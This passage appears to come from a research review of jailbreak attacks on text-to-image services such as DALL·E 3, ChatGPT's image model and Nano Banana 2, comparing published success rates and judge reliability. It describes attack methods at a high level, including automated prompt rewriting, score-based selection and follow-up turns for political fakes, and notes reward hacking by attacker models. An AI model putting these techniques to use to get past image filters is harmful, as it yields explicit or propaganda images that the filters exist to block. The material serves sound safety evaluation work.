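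A model used as a judge may also refuse to judge a picture. On a set of 582 pictures with sexual content, GPT-4.1 refused 242, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error for 261. A study that leaves such pictures out may be leaving out the most explicit ones, and a study that counts them as harmless will report too low a success rate.

RISE used Gemini's scores to guide its search, so it might have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. To check this, Kharlapenko and colleagues scored the 582 pictures with six other models, which agreed with Gemini on 75–84% of them. This makes it less likely that the verdicts are peculiar to Gemini. Different models can still share the same mistakes, so the human check is the better protection.

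### How far people agree

Members of the research team labeled the images themselves. Their instructions were brief, with no examples or detailed rules, while Gemini had long written criteria, so some of their disagreements with Gemini may reflect different standards. The team also had a stake in the results. *Reading Between the Pixels* took a better approach by checking its judge against the majority vote of three volunteers who had no part in designing the attack.

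Where several annotators label the same pictures, researchers can measure how far they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because people who label almost everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_c) / (1 − P_c).

P_o is the observed agreement, the share of annotator pairs who give a picture the same label, averaged over all pictures. P_c is the agreement expected by chance, the sum of the squared shares of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance.

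Suppose annotators call 80% of pictures harmless, 10% borderline and 10% explicit. Chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. If pairs of annotators agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) / 0.34, or 0.41. If they had used the three labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. In extreme cases, kappa can be close to zero even when annotators rarely disagree. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a medical study, reports an item with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027.

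In the RISE study, kappa for nudity was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the service. For the other categories on DALL·E 3, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. People recognize nudity fairly consistently but often disagree about whether a picture is hateful. This is one reason Kharlapenko and colleagues use nudity for their main comparison between methods.

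Low agreement also limits how well any judge can score. If three people disagree about a picture, a program's "error" may only mean that it chose the same label as the minority. But these kappas cover all three labels, so they include disagreements between "harmless" and "borderline", which don't affect the success rate. Agreement on whether a picture is explicit could be higher or lower.

### Correcting a judged rate

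Because judges make mistakes in both directions, a high overall accuracy does not guarantee an accurate success rate. Let α be the true rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a study will report on average:

expected A = r × α + f × (1 − α).

*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) gives realistic error rates for a judge, although that judge assessed text answers, not pictures. On 375 answers, it agreed with the human majority 91.7% of the time. It missed 7.9% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 8.9% of the safe ones. These errors almost cancelled out, so the judge rated 62.1% of the answers harmful, compared with 64% for people.

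The judge's errors would not cancel on a service where violations are rare. With the same error rates and a true rate of 5%, the judge would report 13%. Nearly all the outputs would be harmless, so even a small false-positive rate would produce more false alarms than violations, and the judge's precision would fall from 95% to 35%. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a raw score is too high below a certain true rate and too low above it. For this judge the crossing point is about 53%, and the violation rate on current image services is usually well below that.

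A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look more successful than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates differ, at 60% and 46%, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

If r and f are known, solving the equation for α removes the bias:

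α = (A − f) / (r − f).

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, with r and f estimated from a set of human-labelled examples. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates and can be wide. In one of their examples, with a fairly inaccurate judge, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited test items. An interval of that size would be of little use for a success rate of 3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using the correction indiscriminately. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(r − f)², so a weak judge can produce an unbiased but almost useless estimate.

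Kharlapenko and colleagues use a simpler adjustment for categories in which the judge flagged too many pictures for people to review. They multiply the flagged rate by the judge's precision. For graphic violence on DALL·E 3, the judge flagged 10.1% of prompts, and its precision on a labelled sample was 0.53:

10.1% × 0.53 = 5.4%.

The result estimates how many prompts a human check would confirm, but it is not a confirmed success rate because nobody checked the individual prompts. It also leaves out the violations that the judge missed. Dividing by the judge's recall of 0.84 would account for them and raise the estimate to 6.4%, if that recall also held for the full run.

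The 5.4% has two further problems. The precision comes from a sample of 130 pictures. The judge flagged about 40 and was right about 21 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 0.38 to 0.67, which would put the adjusted rate anywhere from 3.8% to 6.8%. The calculation also applies a per-image precision to a per-prompt rate. If the judge flags two of a prompt's three pictures, the chance that at least one is a real violation is higher than 0.53, and it would be 0.78 if the two verdicts were independent. The adjustment may therefore be somewhat too severe for prompts that often get through.

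Precision has to be measured separately for each service and category. On Nano Banana 2, Gemini's precision was 0.93 for self-injury and 0.38 for graphic violence, so using the wrong one would change the adjusted rate by a factor of more than two. When the flagged rate was below 10%, Kharlapenko and colleagues generally had people review all the flagged pictures instead, because most could have been false alarms. For self-injury on DALL·E 3, this review lowered the rate from 1.8% to 0.9%.

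### Similarity to the request

Several studies also measure fidelity, meaning how closely a picture matches the original request. They usually rely on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which converts both into embeddings in the same space. If u is the embedding of the picture and v that of the sensitive prompt, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

In theory the score can be as high as 1, but in practice a good match between a picture and a text scores much lower. Deng and Chen found an average of 0.274 for 100 harmless prompts and the pictures that the services made from them. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold for a match at 0.26. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports an average of 0.288 for sensitive prompts sent unchanged to an open generator. A difference of a few hundredths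 can therefore separate a good match from a poor one.

Within that range, pictures with higher CLIP scores generally got higher human ratings for how well they matched the original requests. Four people rated 200 pictures for the same study. But according to the study, CLIP similarity is not a measure of safety.

A picture can match most of a request and omit the one detail that made it prohibited. If the request is for a guard beating a prisoner in a cell and the service returns a guard standing beside the prisoner, the CLIP score may be high because the people, uniforms and setting are correct, even though the picture is harmless. According to *When Cultures Meet* (2025), CLIP scores are poor at detecting wrong spatial relationships and are largely insensitive to word order and negation. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) suggests that correct prominent features can dominate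 the score and hide an error elsewhere. In an example from *Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation* (2024), captions with wrong words scored higher than the accurate one.

Conversely, a prohibited picture of some other scene may score poorly against the request and still be a serious failure of the service's filters. An average score over many pictures hides both kinds of case.

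Deng and Chen combine a bypass rate with CLIP similarity. These measures can show that DALL·E 3 accepted a prompt and that the picture resembled the request about as closely as an ordinary picture resembles its own prompt. They can't show that the picture broke the rules, because the study didn't include a check for violations.

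## Success rates in the original studies

Deng and Chen did not check for violations, so all their figures for DACA are bypass rates. Later researchers still compare their own methods with these figures. The results are now historical, since the study tested Midjourney version 6 and DALL·E 3, which OpenAI has since retired.

### Early bypass rates

Deng and Chen assembled 100 sensitive prompts, about 20 in each of five categories, and confirmed that both services consistently refused them. Six attacker models then produced 3,600 rewrites of these prompts, and Deng and Chen sent each rewrite to DALL·E 3 once. The table gives the percentage DALL·E 3 accepted, and the last column gives the average for prompts they selected and sent again.

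| Attacker model | Violence | Gore | Crime | Discrimination | Erotic | Mean | Re-use mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86 | 65 | 92 | 87 | 44 | 74.8 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 45 | 72 | 57 | 26 | 55.2 | 78 |
| Spark V3.0 | 73 | 57 | 78 | 63 | 35 | 61.2 | 96 |
| ChatGLM | 91 | 65 | 67 | 87 | 36 | 69.2 | 94 |
| Qwen-14B | 64 | 34 | 67 | 46 | 23 | 46.8 | 95 |
| Qwen-Max | 96 | 73 | 87 | 82 | 45 | 76.6 | 98 |

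The mean success rate varied by about 30 percentage points between attacker models, and varied even more with the subject of the image. All six models did worst on erotic content and second worst on gore. Deng and Chen attribute the low success rates on erotic content to stricter rules at the image services.

The mean gives each category equal weight, so it depends on which categories a study includes. With GPT-4 as the attacker model, testing only erotic prompts would have given 44%, and testing only violence, crime and discrimination would have given 88%. The results are also less precise than the 3,600 rewritten prompts make them look, because all of the prompts came from the same 100 requests, and versions of one request tend to succeed or fail together.

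The Midjourney test was much smaller. Deng and Chen sent it five of GPT-4's rewritten prompts from each category, and it accepted 16 of the 25 (64%). The 95% confidence interval, about 45% to 80%, includes DALL·E 3's 74.8%. Midjourney's lower rate could therefore be due to chance, though Deng and Chen suggest that it checked prompts more strictly than DALL·E 3.

*Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, August 2024) introduced PGJ, the method in which a language model replaces individual words, and tested it on six generators. The paper's "attack success rate" is also a bypass rate, since it measures the share of rewritten prompts that pass the safety filter.

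The PGJ paper first compared its method with four others on the same 100 sensitive prompts. DALL·E 3 accepted 72% of PGJ's rewritten prompts and 84% of DACA's. But across all six generators, PGJ averaged 91.5% and DACA 66%.

DACA's low average comes mainly from two services, DALL·E 2, where it scored 30%, and Tencent's Hunyuan, where it scored 2%. Huang and colleagues explain that its long prompts exceeded the maximum length these services allowed. This is a real disadvantage for an attacker, but the low scores are weak evidence of how well the safety filters work. All five methods scored 100% on SDXL, an open-source generator, so its results don't help compare them. On the remaining three generators, DACA averaged 88% and PGJ 87%.

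Huang and colleagues then tested PGJ on 1,000 sensitive prompts written by GPT-4. The bypass rate on DALL·E 3 ranged from 60.5% for pornographic prompts to 98% for illegal activities, with a mean of 83.6%. This mean is almost 12 points higher than the 72% in the smaller test, a bigger gap than one would expect from drawing 100 of these prompts at random. With other attacker models, the mean ranged from 77% for GPT-3.5 to about 90% for Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen.

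Deng and Chen checked that the image services refused every original prompt. Huang and colleagues instead used GPT-4o as a text classifier, which passed 12.2% of the original prompts and 43.8% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting made the prompts harder to recognise, but some of the originals may have been mild enough for an image service to accept unchanged.

### Why re-use rates are higher

For the re-use test, Deng and Chen chose 180 prompts for their picture quality and sent each one to DALL·E 3 ten more times. DALL·E 3 accepted half of the prompts all ten times and the rest at least six times. With GPT-4 as the attacker model, the average acceptance rate on re-use was 83%, compared with 74.8% for first attempts.

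A rise of this kind would occur even if the researchers had ignored picture quality. Let p be the chance that a rewritten prompt passes on any one call, and let p vary from prompt to prompt. The expected bypass rate on the first call is the mean of p, written E[p]. If a tester keeps only the prompts that passed and sends them again, the expected rate is

E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p].

The variance cannot be negative, so the second rate is never expected to be lower than the first. Suppose half the prompts pass 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. The first-call rate is 50%. Most of the prompts that pass come from the 90% half, so the expected pass rate for this group on the next call is 82%, even though no prompt has improved.

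The smallest attacker model, Qwen-14B, did very well at re-use. DALL·E 3 accepted only 46.8% of its prompts on the first call but 95% of its selected prompts on later calls, probably because its prompts fell into two groups, one that nearly always passed and one that nearly always failed.

Midjourney's re-use rate of 84% comes from only five prompts, which Deng and Chen chose because their pictures matched the original requests most closely. They sent each prompt ten more times and received four pictures per accepted call, for a maximum of 200 pictures. With so few prompts, a different five could have given a very different result.

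### Rates that include a judge

Wen and colleagues use a stricter measure for CRACK, the method that revises a prompt with the help of imitation filters. A prompt succeeds only if it passes every filter and an automated judge labels the resulting picture unsafe. They use three sets of sensitive prompts: I2P, which covers many kinds of harm; UnsafeDiff, which covers violence, gore and discrimination; and NSFW-200, which covers adult content. The judge is Q16 for the first two sets and NudeNet for the third.

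CRACK's highest success rate is 99.63%, for re-used prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old open-source model. The researchers left the model's built-in safety checker on and added external filters themselves, one at a time. The 99.63% comes from the I2P prompts with a text classifier as the added filter. When CRACK had to find new prompts under the same conditions, it succeeded 90.23% of the time. Across all five added filters and three prompt sets, its success rate with new prompts ranged from 74.25% to 99.30%.

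The results on DALL·E 3 were much lower.

| CRACK's success rate | I2P | UnsafeDiff | NSFW-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, new prompts | 83.01–99.30% | 78.69–98.36% | 74.25–93.61% |
| DALL·E 3, new prompts | 43.57% | 49.02% | 39.01% |
| DALL·E 3, re-used prompts | 23.01% | 21.66% | 25.16% |

CRACK's success rate against the commercial service was roughly half its rate against the open-source generator. Both tests used the same method, prompts and judges, so this is better evidence of a difference between the targets than a comparison between two separate studies would be. The evidence is still imperfect because a judge's accuracy can vary between generators.

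Re-using CRACK's prompts lowered the success rate on DALL·E 3, whereas re-use raised the rate for DACA. The formula above does not apply to CRACK, because it revises a new prompt over several rounds. A re-used prompt gets no further revision and must produce another picture that the judge rates as unsafe. If a service's filters vary and its pictures are random, an attacker may need to send a working prompt several times.

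Wen and colleagues' success rates of 43.57% and 49.02%, measured with Q16, could be too high, and their 39.01%, measured with NudeNet, could be too low. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests on DALL·E 3, nearly three-quarters of Q16's nudity flags were wrong, and NudeNet missed most of the explicit pictures. Those error rates don't apply directly to Wen and colleagues' pictures, many of which show other kinds of harm.

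Wen and colleagues also use CLIP to check how well the pictures match the text, but they define the score as a comparison with the rewritten prompt. A high score therefore shows that the generator followed the rewritten prompt, not that the picture matches the original request. The paper's reporting is also inconsistent, as two of the NSFW-200 results for Stable Diffusion are exactly ten points lower in the discussion than in the main table.

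An experiment with parts of CRACK switched off gives some idea of how much feedback contributes. On Stable Diffusion with a filter that examines text and picture together, the attacker model alone succeeded on 55–60% of prompts, depending on the set, while the complete system succeeded on 76–83%. With only the imitation filters removed, the system succeeded on 30–44%, which is worse than with no feedback at all. Wen and colleagues describe the components as complementary but do not explain why partial feedback did worse than none.

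CRACK's developers compared it with several earlier methods, including Atlas, which its developers later renamed JailFuzzer. Atlas uses language-model agents to revise prompts repeatedly. In this comparison, its success rate with new prompts on Stable Diffusion ranged from 13.16% to 88.01%, depending on the added filter, the prompts and the judge. CRACK's developers had less reason to tune Atlas than their own system.

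Studies of other methods count success in different units. Zhang and colleagues report that Reason2Attack has a higher success rate than earlier methods and produces prompts that also work on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. One success may come from as many as 24 pictures, so the comparison is fair only if the other methods had as many chances. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* describes Chain-of-Jailbreak as steering a service towards a prohibited picture over several steps, so the natural unit is the whole sequence, which may contain many calls to the target.

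### Political images

Most early studies focused on sex and violence. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *PC²*, instead tried to produce fake pictures of real politicians, such as a head of government holding an extremist flag. Nudity and gore detectors may not flag such an image. It is useful as propaganda only if viewers recognise the person, so a method that passes the filter by making the subject anonymous has failed.

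Choi and colleagues wrote 240 sensitive prompts involving 36 public figures. Of these, 121 asked for an object or gesture and 119 for a political message written in the picture. They sent the prompts to OpenAI's gpt-image-1 through the ChatGPT website in November 2025, with three language models handling the conversation. None of the 240 prompts produced a picture when written in plain English.

GPT-4o then produced many alternative wordings, and a scoring formula chose among them. An attempt succeeded if the service returned a picture, the intended person was recognisable, and the picture kept the politically sensitive content of the request.

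| Language model in ChatGPT | Successes out of 240 | Success rate | Objects and gestures | Written messages | Random choice of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 207 | 86.25% | 87.60% | 84.87% | 27.92% |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 68.33% | 85.95% | 50.42% | 25.42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 183 | 76.25% | 73.55% | 78.99% | 31.67% |

*How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, the Help Net Security article that brought the study to wider attention in January 2026, gives a success rate of "up to 86%", which is the highest of three results. All three models used the same image generator, so the differences probably come mainly from how each one handled the prompt. The rate was lower with GPT-5 almost entirely because successes for written messages fell from 101 to 60, while those for objects and gestures fell only from 106 to 104. The next model, GPT-5.1, was more resistant to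 requests for objects but less resistant to requests for written messages, so newer models were not consistently safer.

Choosing the wording at random reduced the success rate to about 25–32%. Having a language model rewrite the prompt was therefore much less effective than having it write many versions and carefully selecting one. Choi and colleagues also adjusted the selection for each language model after trying four settings on 60 samples. With GPT-4o, the success rate ranged from 68.33% to 86.67% across these settings. If those samples overlapped with the 240 test prompts, the final success rates are somewhat inflated.

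Five people judged the pictures, which avoids the known weaknesses of NudeNet and Q16. After agreeing on guidelines, they all labelled the same 20 pictures, with high agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84). They then divided the main set among themselves, so only one person judged each picture. The high agreement makes this less worrying, but it was measured on only 20 pictures.

The judges assessed whether a picture fulfilled the request, not whether it broke OpenAI's rules. The refusal of all 240 plain prompts suggests that the service blocked them because of the scenes they described, but it might have allowed some of the same pictures as satire or commentary. The 86.25% is therefore a well-checked attack success rate, but not a confirmed success rate in the sense used here.

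An attempt could also take more than one message. ChatGPT sometimes offered several interpretations of a prompt and asked the user to choose one before it drew anything. Choi and colleagues then continued the conversation, so their rates measure the outcome of a short exchange for each sensitive prompt. Counting only single messages would give lower rates.

These results are difficult to compare with earlier ones because a prompt counts as a success only if the picture shows a recognisable person. DACA scored 0% and PGJ 4.96% on the 121 prompts about objects and gestures with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. DACA's prompts could pass the filter, but the pictures showed anonymous people. Under Deng and Chen's definition, such a prompt would have counted as a success.

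### Prompts written by people

*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks*, published in 2026, tested five types of prompts that people wrote without automated search. The most successful type had a success rate of 74.47% on an early version of Stable Diffusion with four pictures per prompt, and 54.95% with one.

If every prompt had the same independent 54.95% chance of success on each picture, about 96% would have succeeded within four tries. The actual figure was more than 20 percentage points lower, so some prompts must have worked repeatedly while others almost never did. DACA's re-use results show the same pattern, which limits how much an attacker gains by repeating a prompt.

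The 74.47% figure used Q16 as the judge. Averaged across three automated judges, the five human-written types scored between 35.54% and 71.50% with four pictures per prompt. SneakyPrompt, an automated search for substitute tokens, scored 37.89% on the same measure, lower than four of the five types. Three other automated methods averaged between 73.27% and 86.56%, higher than all five. These methods rely on mathematical optimisation or auxiliary models and do not simply ask a language model for a fluent rewording, so the comparison doesn't show whether a language model writes better prompts than a person.

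The study also tried the human-written prompts on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts for each type on each service. Success rates ranged from 49.33% to 74.00% and averaged 60.4%. On Stable Diffusion, the five types averaged about 51% across the three judges. The higher rates on the commercial services are surprising because those services have much stronger safeguards.

These results warrant caution. The study relied on existing safety checkers and informal inspection of the pictures, which it acknowledges may not match human judgement or the companies' policies. Unlike Choi and colleagues, it does not report how often the services accepted the same requests in plain wording. Four of the 20 published rates also do not correspond to a whole number of successes in 150 attempts. For example, 73.67% would require 110.5 successes.

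Nothing in the results suggests that an attacker needs a language model to write a successful prompt. Without feedback, CRACK's attacker model succeeded on 49–86% of prompts on Stable Diffusion, a range that overlaps with the results for human-written prompts. The comparison is rough because the filters, prompts and number of pictures differed.

Automation makes a clearer difference to the number of prompts an attacker can produce and compare. Deng and Chen tested 3,600 wordings. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that comparing prompts matters as much as producing many, since selecting a wording by score instead of at random raised the success rate on GPT-4o by 58 percentage points. A person could also write many versions and keep the best, but would need much more time and some skill. The prompts in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks* were written by people who had studied the subject systematically,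 so an ordinary user might have been less successful.

### Which figures can be compared

The table gives results for new prompts only. Years are those of publication.

| Study | Target | Year | What counts as one attempt | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Chen | DALL·E 3 | 2023 | One rewritten prompt, sent once | None | 46.8–76.6% |
| Deng and Chen | Midjourney V6 | 2023 | One rewritten prompt, sent once | None | 64% |
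| Huang and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | 2024 | One rewritten prompt | None | 72% on 100 prompts; 83.6% on 1,000 |
| Wen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with added filters | 2026 | One prompt after several rounds of revision | Q16 or NudeNet | 74.25–99.30% |
| Wen and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | 2026 | One prompt after several rounds of revision | Q16 or NudeNet | 39.01–49.02% |
| Choi and colleagues | gpt-image-1 through ChatGPT | 2026 | One sensitive prompt, sometimes with a follow-up message | People | 68.33–86.25% |
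| *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* | Early Stable Diffusion | 2026 | One human-written prompt, best of four pictures | Average of three automated judges | 35.54–71.50% |
| *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* | Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen | 2026 | One of 150 attempts per prompt type | Safety checkers and inspection | 49.33–74.00% |

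The DALL·E 3 rows from Deng and Chen and from Huang and colleagues are roughly comparable, since both give bypass rates for individual rewritten prompts. But the two studies started from different sensitive prompts, and the service may have changed between the tests. Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on the same 100 prompts, where DACA scored 84% and PGJ 72%. That comparison is better evidence of which method passed DALL·E 3's filters more often.

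Wen and colleagues' two rows can be compared with each other, and so can Choi and colleagues' results for the three ChatGPT models. Neither study's rates should be compared with the bypass rates. DACA's 74.8% on DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 is higher than CRACK's 39–49%, but a harmless picture would have counted as a success only for DACA. Choi and colleagues' 86.25% doesn't show that ChatGPT is less safe than DALL·E 3, because the studies used different kinds of requests and different standards for success.

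The two similar-looking Stable Diffusion rows differ in their added filters and in what they allow: one permits several revisions of a prompt, and the other permits four pictures from an unchanged prompt. A fair comparison of human and automated prompt writing would use the same refused requests, the same number of calls to the target model, and the same people to judge the pictures, without telling them whether a person or a language model wrote each prompt.

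## Whether the rates hold on commercial services

The published success rates come from different services, dates and judges, so the most direct check is to rerun the methods under one standard. Kharlapenko and colleagues did this for several methods in the September 2026 paper that introduced RISE. They tested the older methods mainly on DALL·E 3 and on a local system with an adjustable filter. They also ran RISE on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, at its default moderation setting, and on Google's Nano Banana 2. They left out Midjourney because it has no public API suitable for controlled tests.

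The team works for White Circle, which Infobae describes as a security company specialising in AI. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that image services are vulnerable. Its researchers also developed RISE, which gives them a reason to find that competing methods do badly.

### Older methods on DALL·E 3

Kharlapenko and colleagues first confirmed that three of the older methods worked on open-source generators. SneakyPrompt had a success rate of 100%, PGJ 96% and MACPrompt 92%, all within four percentage points of the published figures. On DALL·E 3, none of the three produced an image that people confirmed as a violation.

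The methods also scored no successes on DALL·E 3 by their own judges, so the stricter human standard cannot explain the drop. A more likely explanation is the difference between the targets. The open-source tests used SDXL and a version of Stable Diffusion that steers images away from unsafe content, and neither has the layers of filters of a commercial service.

PGJ's confirmed success rate of 0% could be consistent with the earlier results. Huang and colleagues' 60.5% for pornographic prompts was a bypass rate, so DALL·E 3 may have accepted many of the prompts but drawn harmless pictures. OpenAI may also have tightened the filters between the two studies. Kharlapenko and colleagues do not report how many prompts the service accepted, so it is impossible to tell whether either explanation is right.

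A result of zero successes also has a margin of error. SneakyPrompt's test used about 200 prompts, and if each had the same independent chance of success, a true rate of up to 1.5% would still be compatible with that result.

The reproductions differ in quality. The team used the original researchers' code for SneakyPrompt, but rebuilt MACPrompt from its published description and adapted PGJ. It used a different attacker model for both MACPrompt and PGJ because the current commercial models refuse the task. PGJ scored 96% on SDXL, which the team takes as confirmation that its version works. This is weak evidence, since all five methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison scored 100% on that generator.

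The team checked some other methods less thoroughly. It sent DALL·E 3 a set of prompts from a method called GhostPrompt, without running the full optimisation, and the judge flagged none of the pictures. It also tested 2,048 prompts released by the developers of another method, DREAM. The judge counted 0.8% of them as successes on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. These prompts came from tests on an old version of Stable Diffusion, so the result is weak evidence of how DREAM would do if it could adapt to the newer services.

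Kharlapenko and colleagues did not report re-running DACA, CRACK or Reason2Attack, so their results do not show what share of DACA's accepted prompts produced prohibited pictures. They also did not test political images, so their results are not evidence against the success rates of 68–86% that Choi and colleagues found on ChatGPT with human judges.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes tests of Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 with PGJ and another attack, GenBreak. In the worst case, 54% of Nano Banana Pro's results and 19.67% of Seedream's were safe. The accompanying paper, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), covers seven models. These figures are a reason not to assume that older methods fail on every commercial service. They are compatible with PGJ's 0% on DALL·E 3, because the services and standards differ and the worst case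 may come from GenBreak.

Seedream also refused more requests than Nano Banana Pro, but XSafeAI found that Seedream's pictures were more harmful when its filters failed. Ranking the two services by bypass rate alone could therefore have put them in the wrong order.

### From 17 prompts to three images

RPG-RT, which trains an attacker model on the target service's responses, had the most striking drop in the re-evaluation. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025), which introduced RPG-RT, argued that earlier methods had trouble achieving consistent results on commercial services. It reported a 31.33% success rate for RPG-RT on DALL·E 3.

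That figure came from ten hand-picked prompts that are not public. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose 33 of the starting prompts that RPG-RT's developers had released and called the target model 30 times for each, for a total of 990 calls. NudeNet, the method's own judge, counted 17 of the 33 prompts (52%) as successes. Gemini, using the team's written criteria, flagged three of the 990 images (0.3%).

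These two percentages exaggerate the effect of changing the judge, because the denominator changed as well. NudeNet's figure counts a prompt as a success if any of its 30 images is flagged, while Gemini's counts individual images. Three images can come from one, two or three prompts, so Gemini's success rate per prompt was

1/33 to 3/33, or 3.0% to 9.1%.

By this measure, the better judge reduced the number of successes by a factor of about 6 to 17. Based on the raw percentages, the factor would seem to be 170.

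Taking the best of 30 images also magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose a service never produces a prohibited image, but the judge wrongly flags 2.4% of harmless ones. If those errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 images is

1 − 0.976³⁰ ≈ 52%.

A judge with a seemingly small false-positive rate could therefore produce RPG-RT's entire success rate without a single real violation.

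### Weak judges and borrowed prompts

A weak judge does more damage when a method also uses it for training. The attacker model is rewarded for the judge's mistakes and may learn to cause them, which is known as reward hacking. The clearest example in the study is Curiosity, a method that rewards an attacker model for finding new kinds of successful prompts. On the local system, the classifier used in its training counted every attempt as a success, but Gemini flagged none of the images.

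To test how much the training judge mattered, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained each method again with Gemini as the judge. The table shows the share of images Gemini flagged after each kind of training.

| Method | Target | Trained with its own judge | Trained with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Local system, permissive filter | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| FGPI | Local system, permissive filter | 2.9% | 8.3% |
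| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

All three methods improved. Training with FGPI's own judge had barely helped, since the untrained attacker model already scored 2.5%. Some of the methods' poor results were therefore due to the judge, not the underlying idea.

FGPI's developers reported a success rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3. They had not released their code or training data, so Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it on the local system. Their results make the published figure doubtful but are not a direct test of it.

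Even with a better judge, RPG-RT had few successes on DALL·E 3, and those depended on its human-written starting prompts. Such an attack can quickly become obsolete, because once an operator blocks the original prompts, small variations on them are likely to fail too.

RISE still did better than the improved RPG-RT. In RISE's first stage on DALL·E 3, Gemini flagged at least one of three images for 11.84% of prompts, so it flagged between 3.9% and 11.84% of the images, compared with 1.7% for RPG-RT. On this measure, RISE's advantage could be as small as a factor of about two.

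### From a permissive filter to a strict one

On the local system, the researchers could measure how much success depended on the filter. They used FLUX.2-klein, an open image generator, with OpenAI's moderation classifier. The classifier gives each picture a score s between 0 and 1 for sexual content, and the filter blocks the picture if the score reaches a threshold τ. The filter therefore lets through

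A(τ) = {x : s(x) < τ}.

At the permissive setting, τ = 0.85, the filter blocks only pictures that the classifier gives a high probability of being unsafe. At the strict setting, τ = 0.05, even a low probability is enough. Every picture that passes the strict filter also passes the permissive one, but not vice versa. An attacker model trained at the permissive setting gets no extra reward for a picture that scores 0.01 instead of 0.80, so the reward does not train it to pass the strict filter.

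As expected, the attacker models that had reached 13.0% with Curiosity and 8.3% with FGPI both fell to 0% at the strict setting. The generator was the same, so the stricter threshold must have caused the drop. With one image per rewrite, FGPI went from about 31 successful images to none.

Training directly against the strict filter did not help, because there were too few successes to learn from. When the researchers collected examples for FGPI at the permissive setting, 1,444 target calls produced 51 images that Gemini flagged, or 3.5%. At the strict setting, 1,550 calls produced three, or 0.2%. Most of the few successes at the strict setting came from the human-written starting prompts, not from anything the attacker model had learned.

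RISE sometimes got past the strict filter. Over three runs, its average judged success rate was 4.75% per prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Two runs with four times as many calls scored 4.58% and 5.57%, so a longer search made little difference to the rate. Gemini judged the images, and people might have rejected some that it accepted.

Improvements on a local system may also fail to carry over to a commercial one. The researchers trained one of their own attacker models on the results of a RISE search, and its judged success rate on the local system rose from 3.91% to 6.82%. On DALL·E 3, however, the trained model scored 5.35%, lower than the untrained model's 6.19%.

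Kharlapenko and colleagues use the strict setting as a stand-in for commercial services because older methods fail on both. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because DALL·E 3 differs from the local system in its generator, filters and prompt revision. The experiment cannot show which of these differences caused a particular method to fail.

### RISE's success rate for nudity

RISE's first stage, the search for strategies, made up to 2,500 target calls on each service. The second stage made up to 1,500 more with the best five strategies, favouring those that continued to do well. The rates are again per prompt, with three calls for each prompt.

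The table gives the results for female nudity. Each cell shows the rate according to Gemini, followed by the confirmed success rate.

| Service | Search stage | Best five strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% / 5.16% | 24.44% / 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% / 5.72% | 15.80% / 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% / 1.52% | 5.06% / 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% / 40.1% | Not reported |

In the second stage, human reviewers rejected between a third and almost half of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes. The reviewers belonged to the research team, and a stricter outside reviewer could have lowered the success rates further.

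The study's headline figure of 13.33% applies only to DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had retired before the study appeared. The confirmed rate for GPT-Image-2 was about a quarter of that. Some news coverage applied the 13.33% too widely. Infobae reported that OpenAI's image generators had produced explicit content in 13% of attempts, and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* gave the same approximate figure for tests that included GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2.

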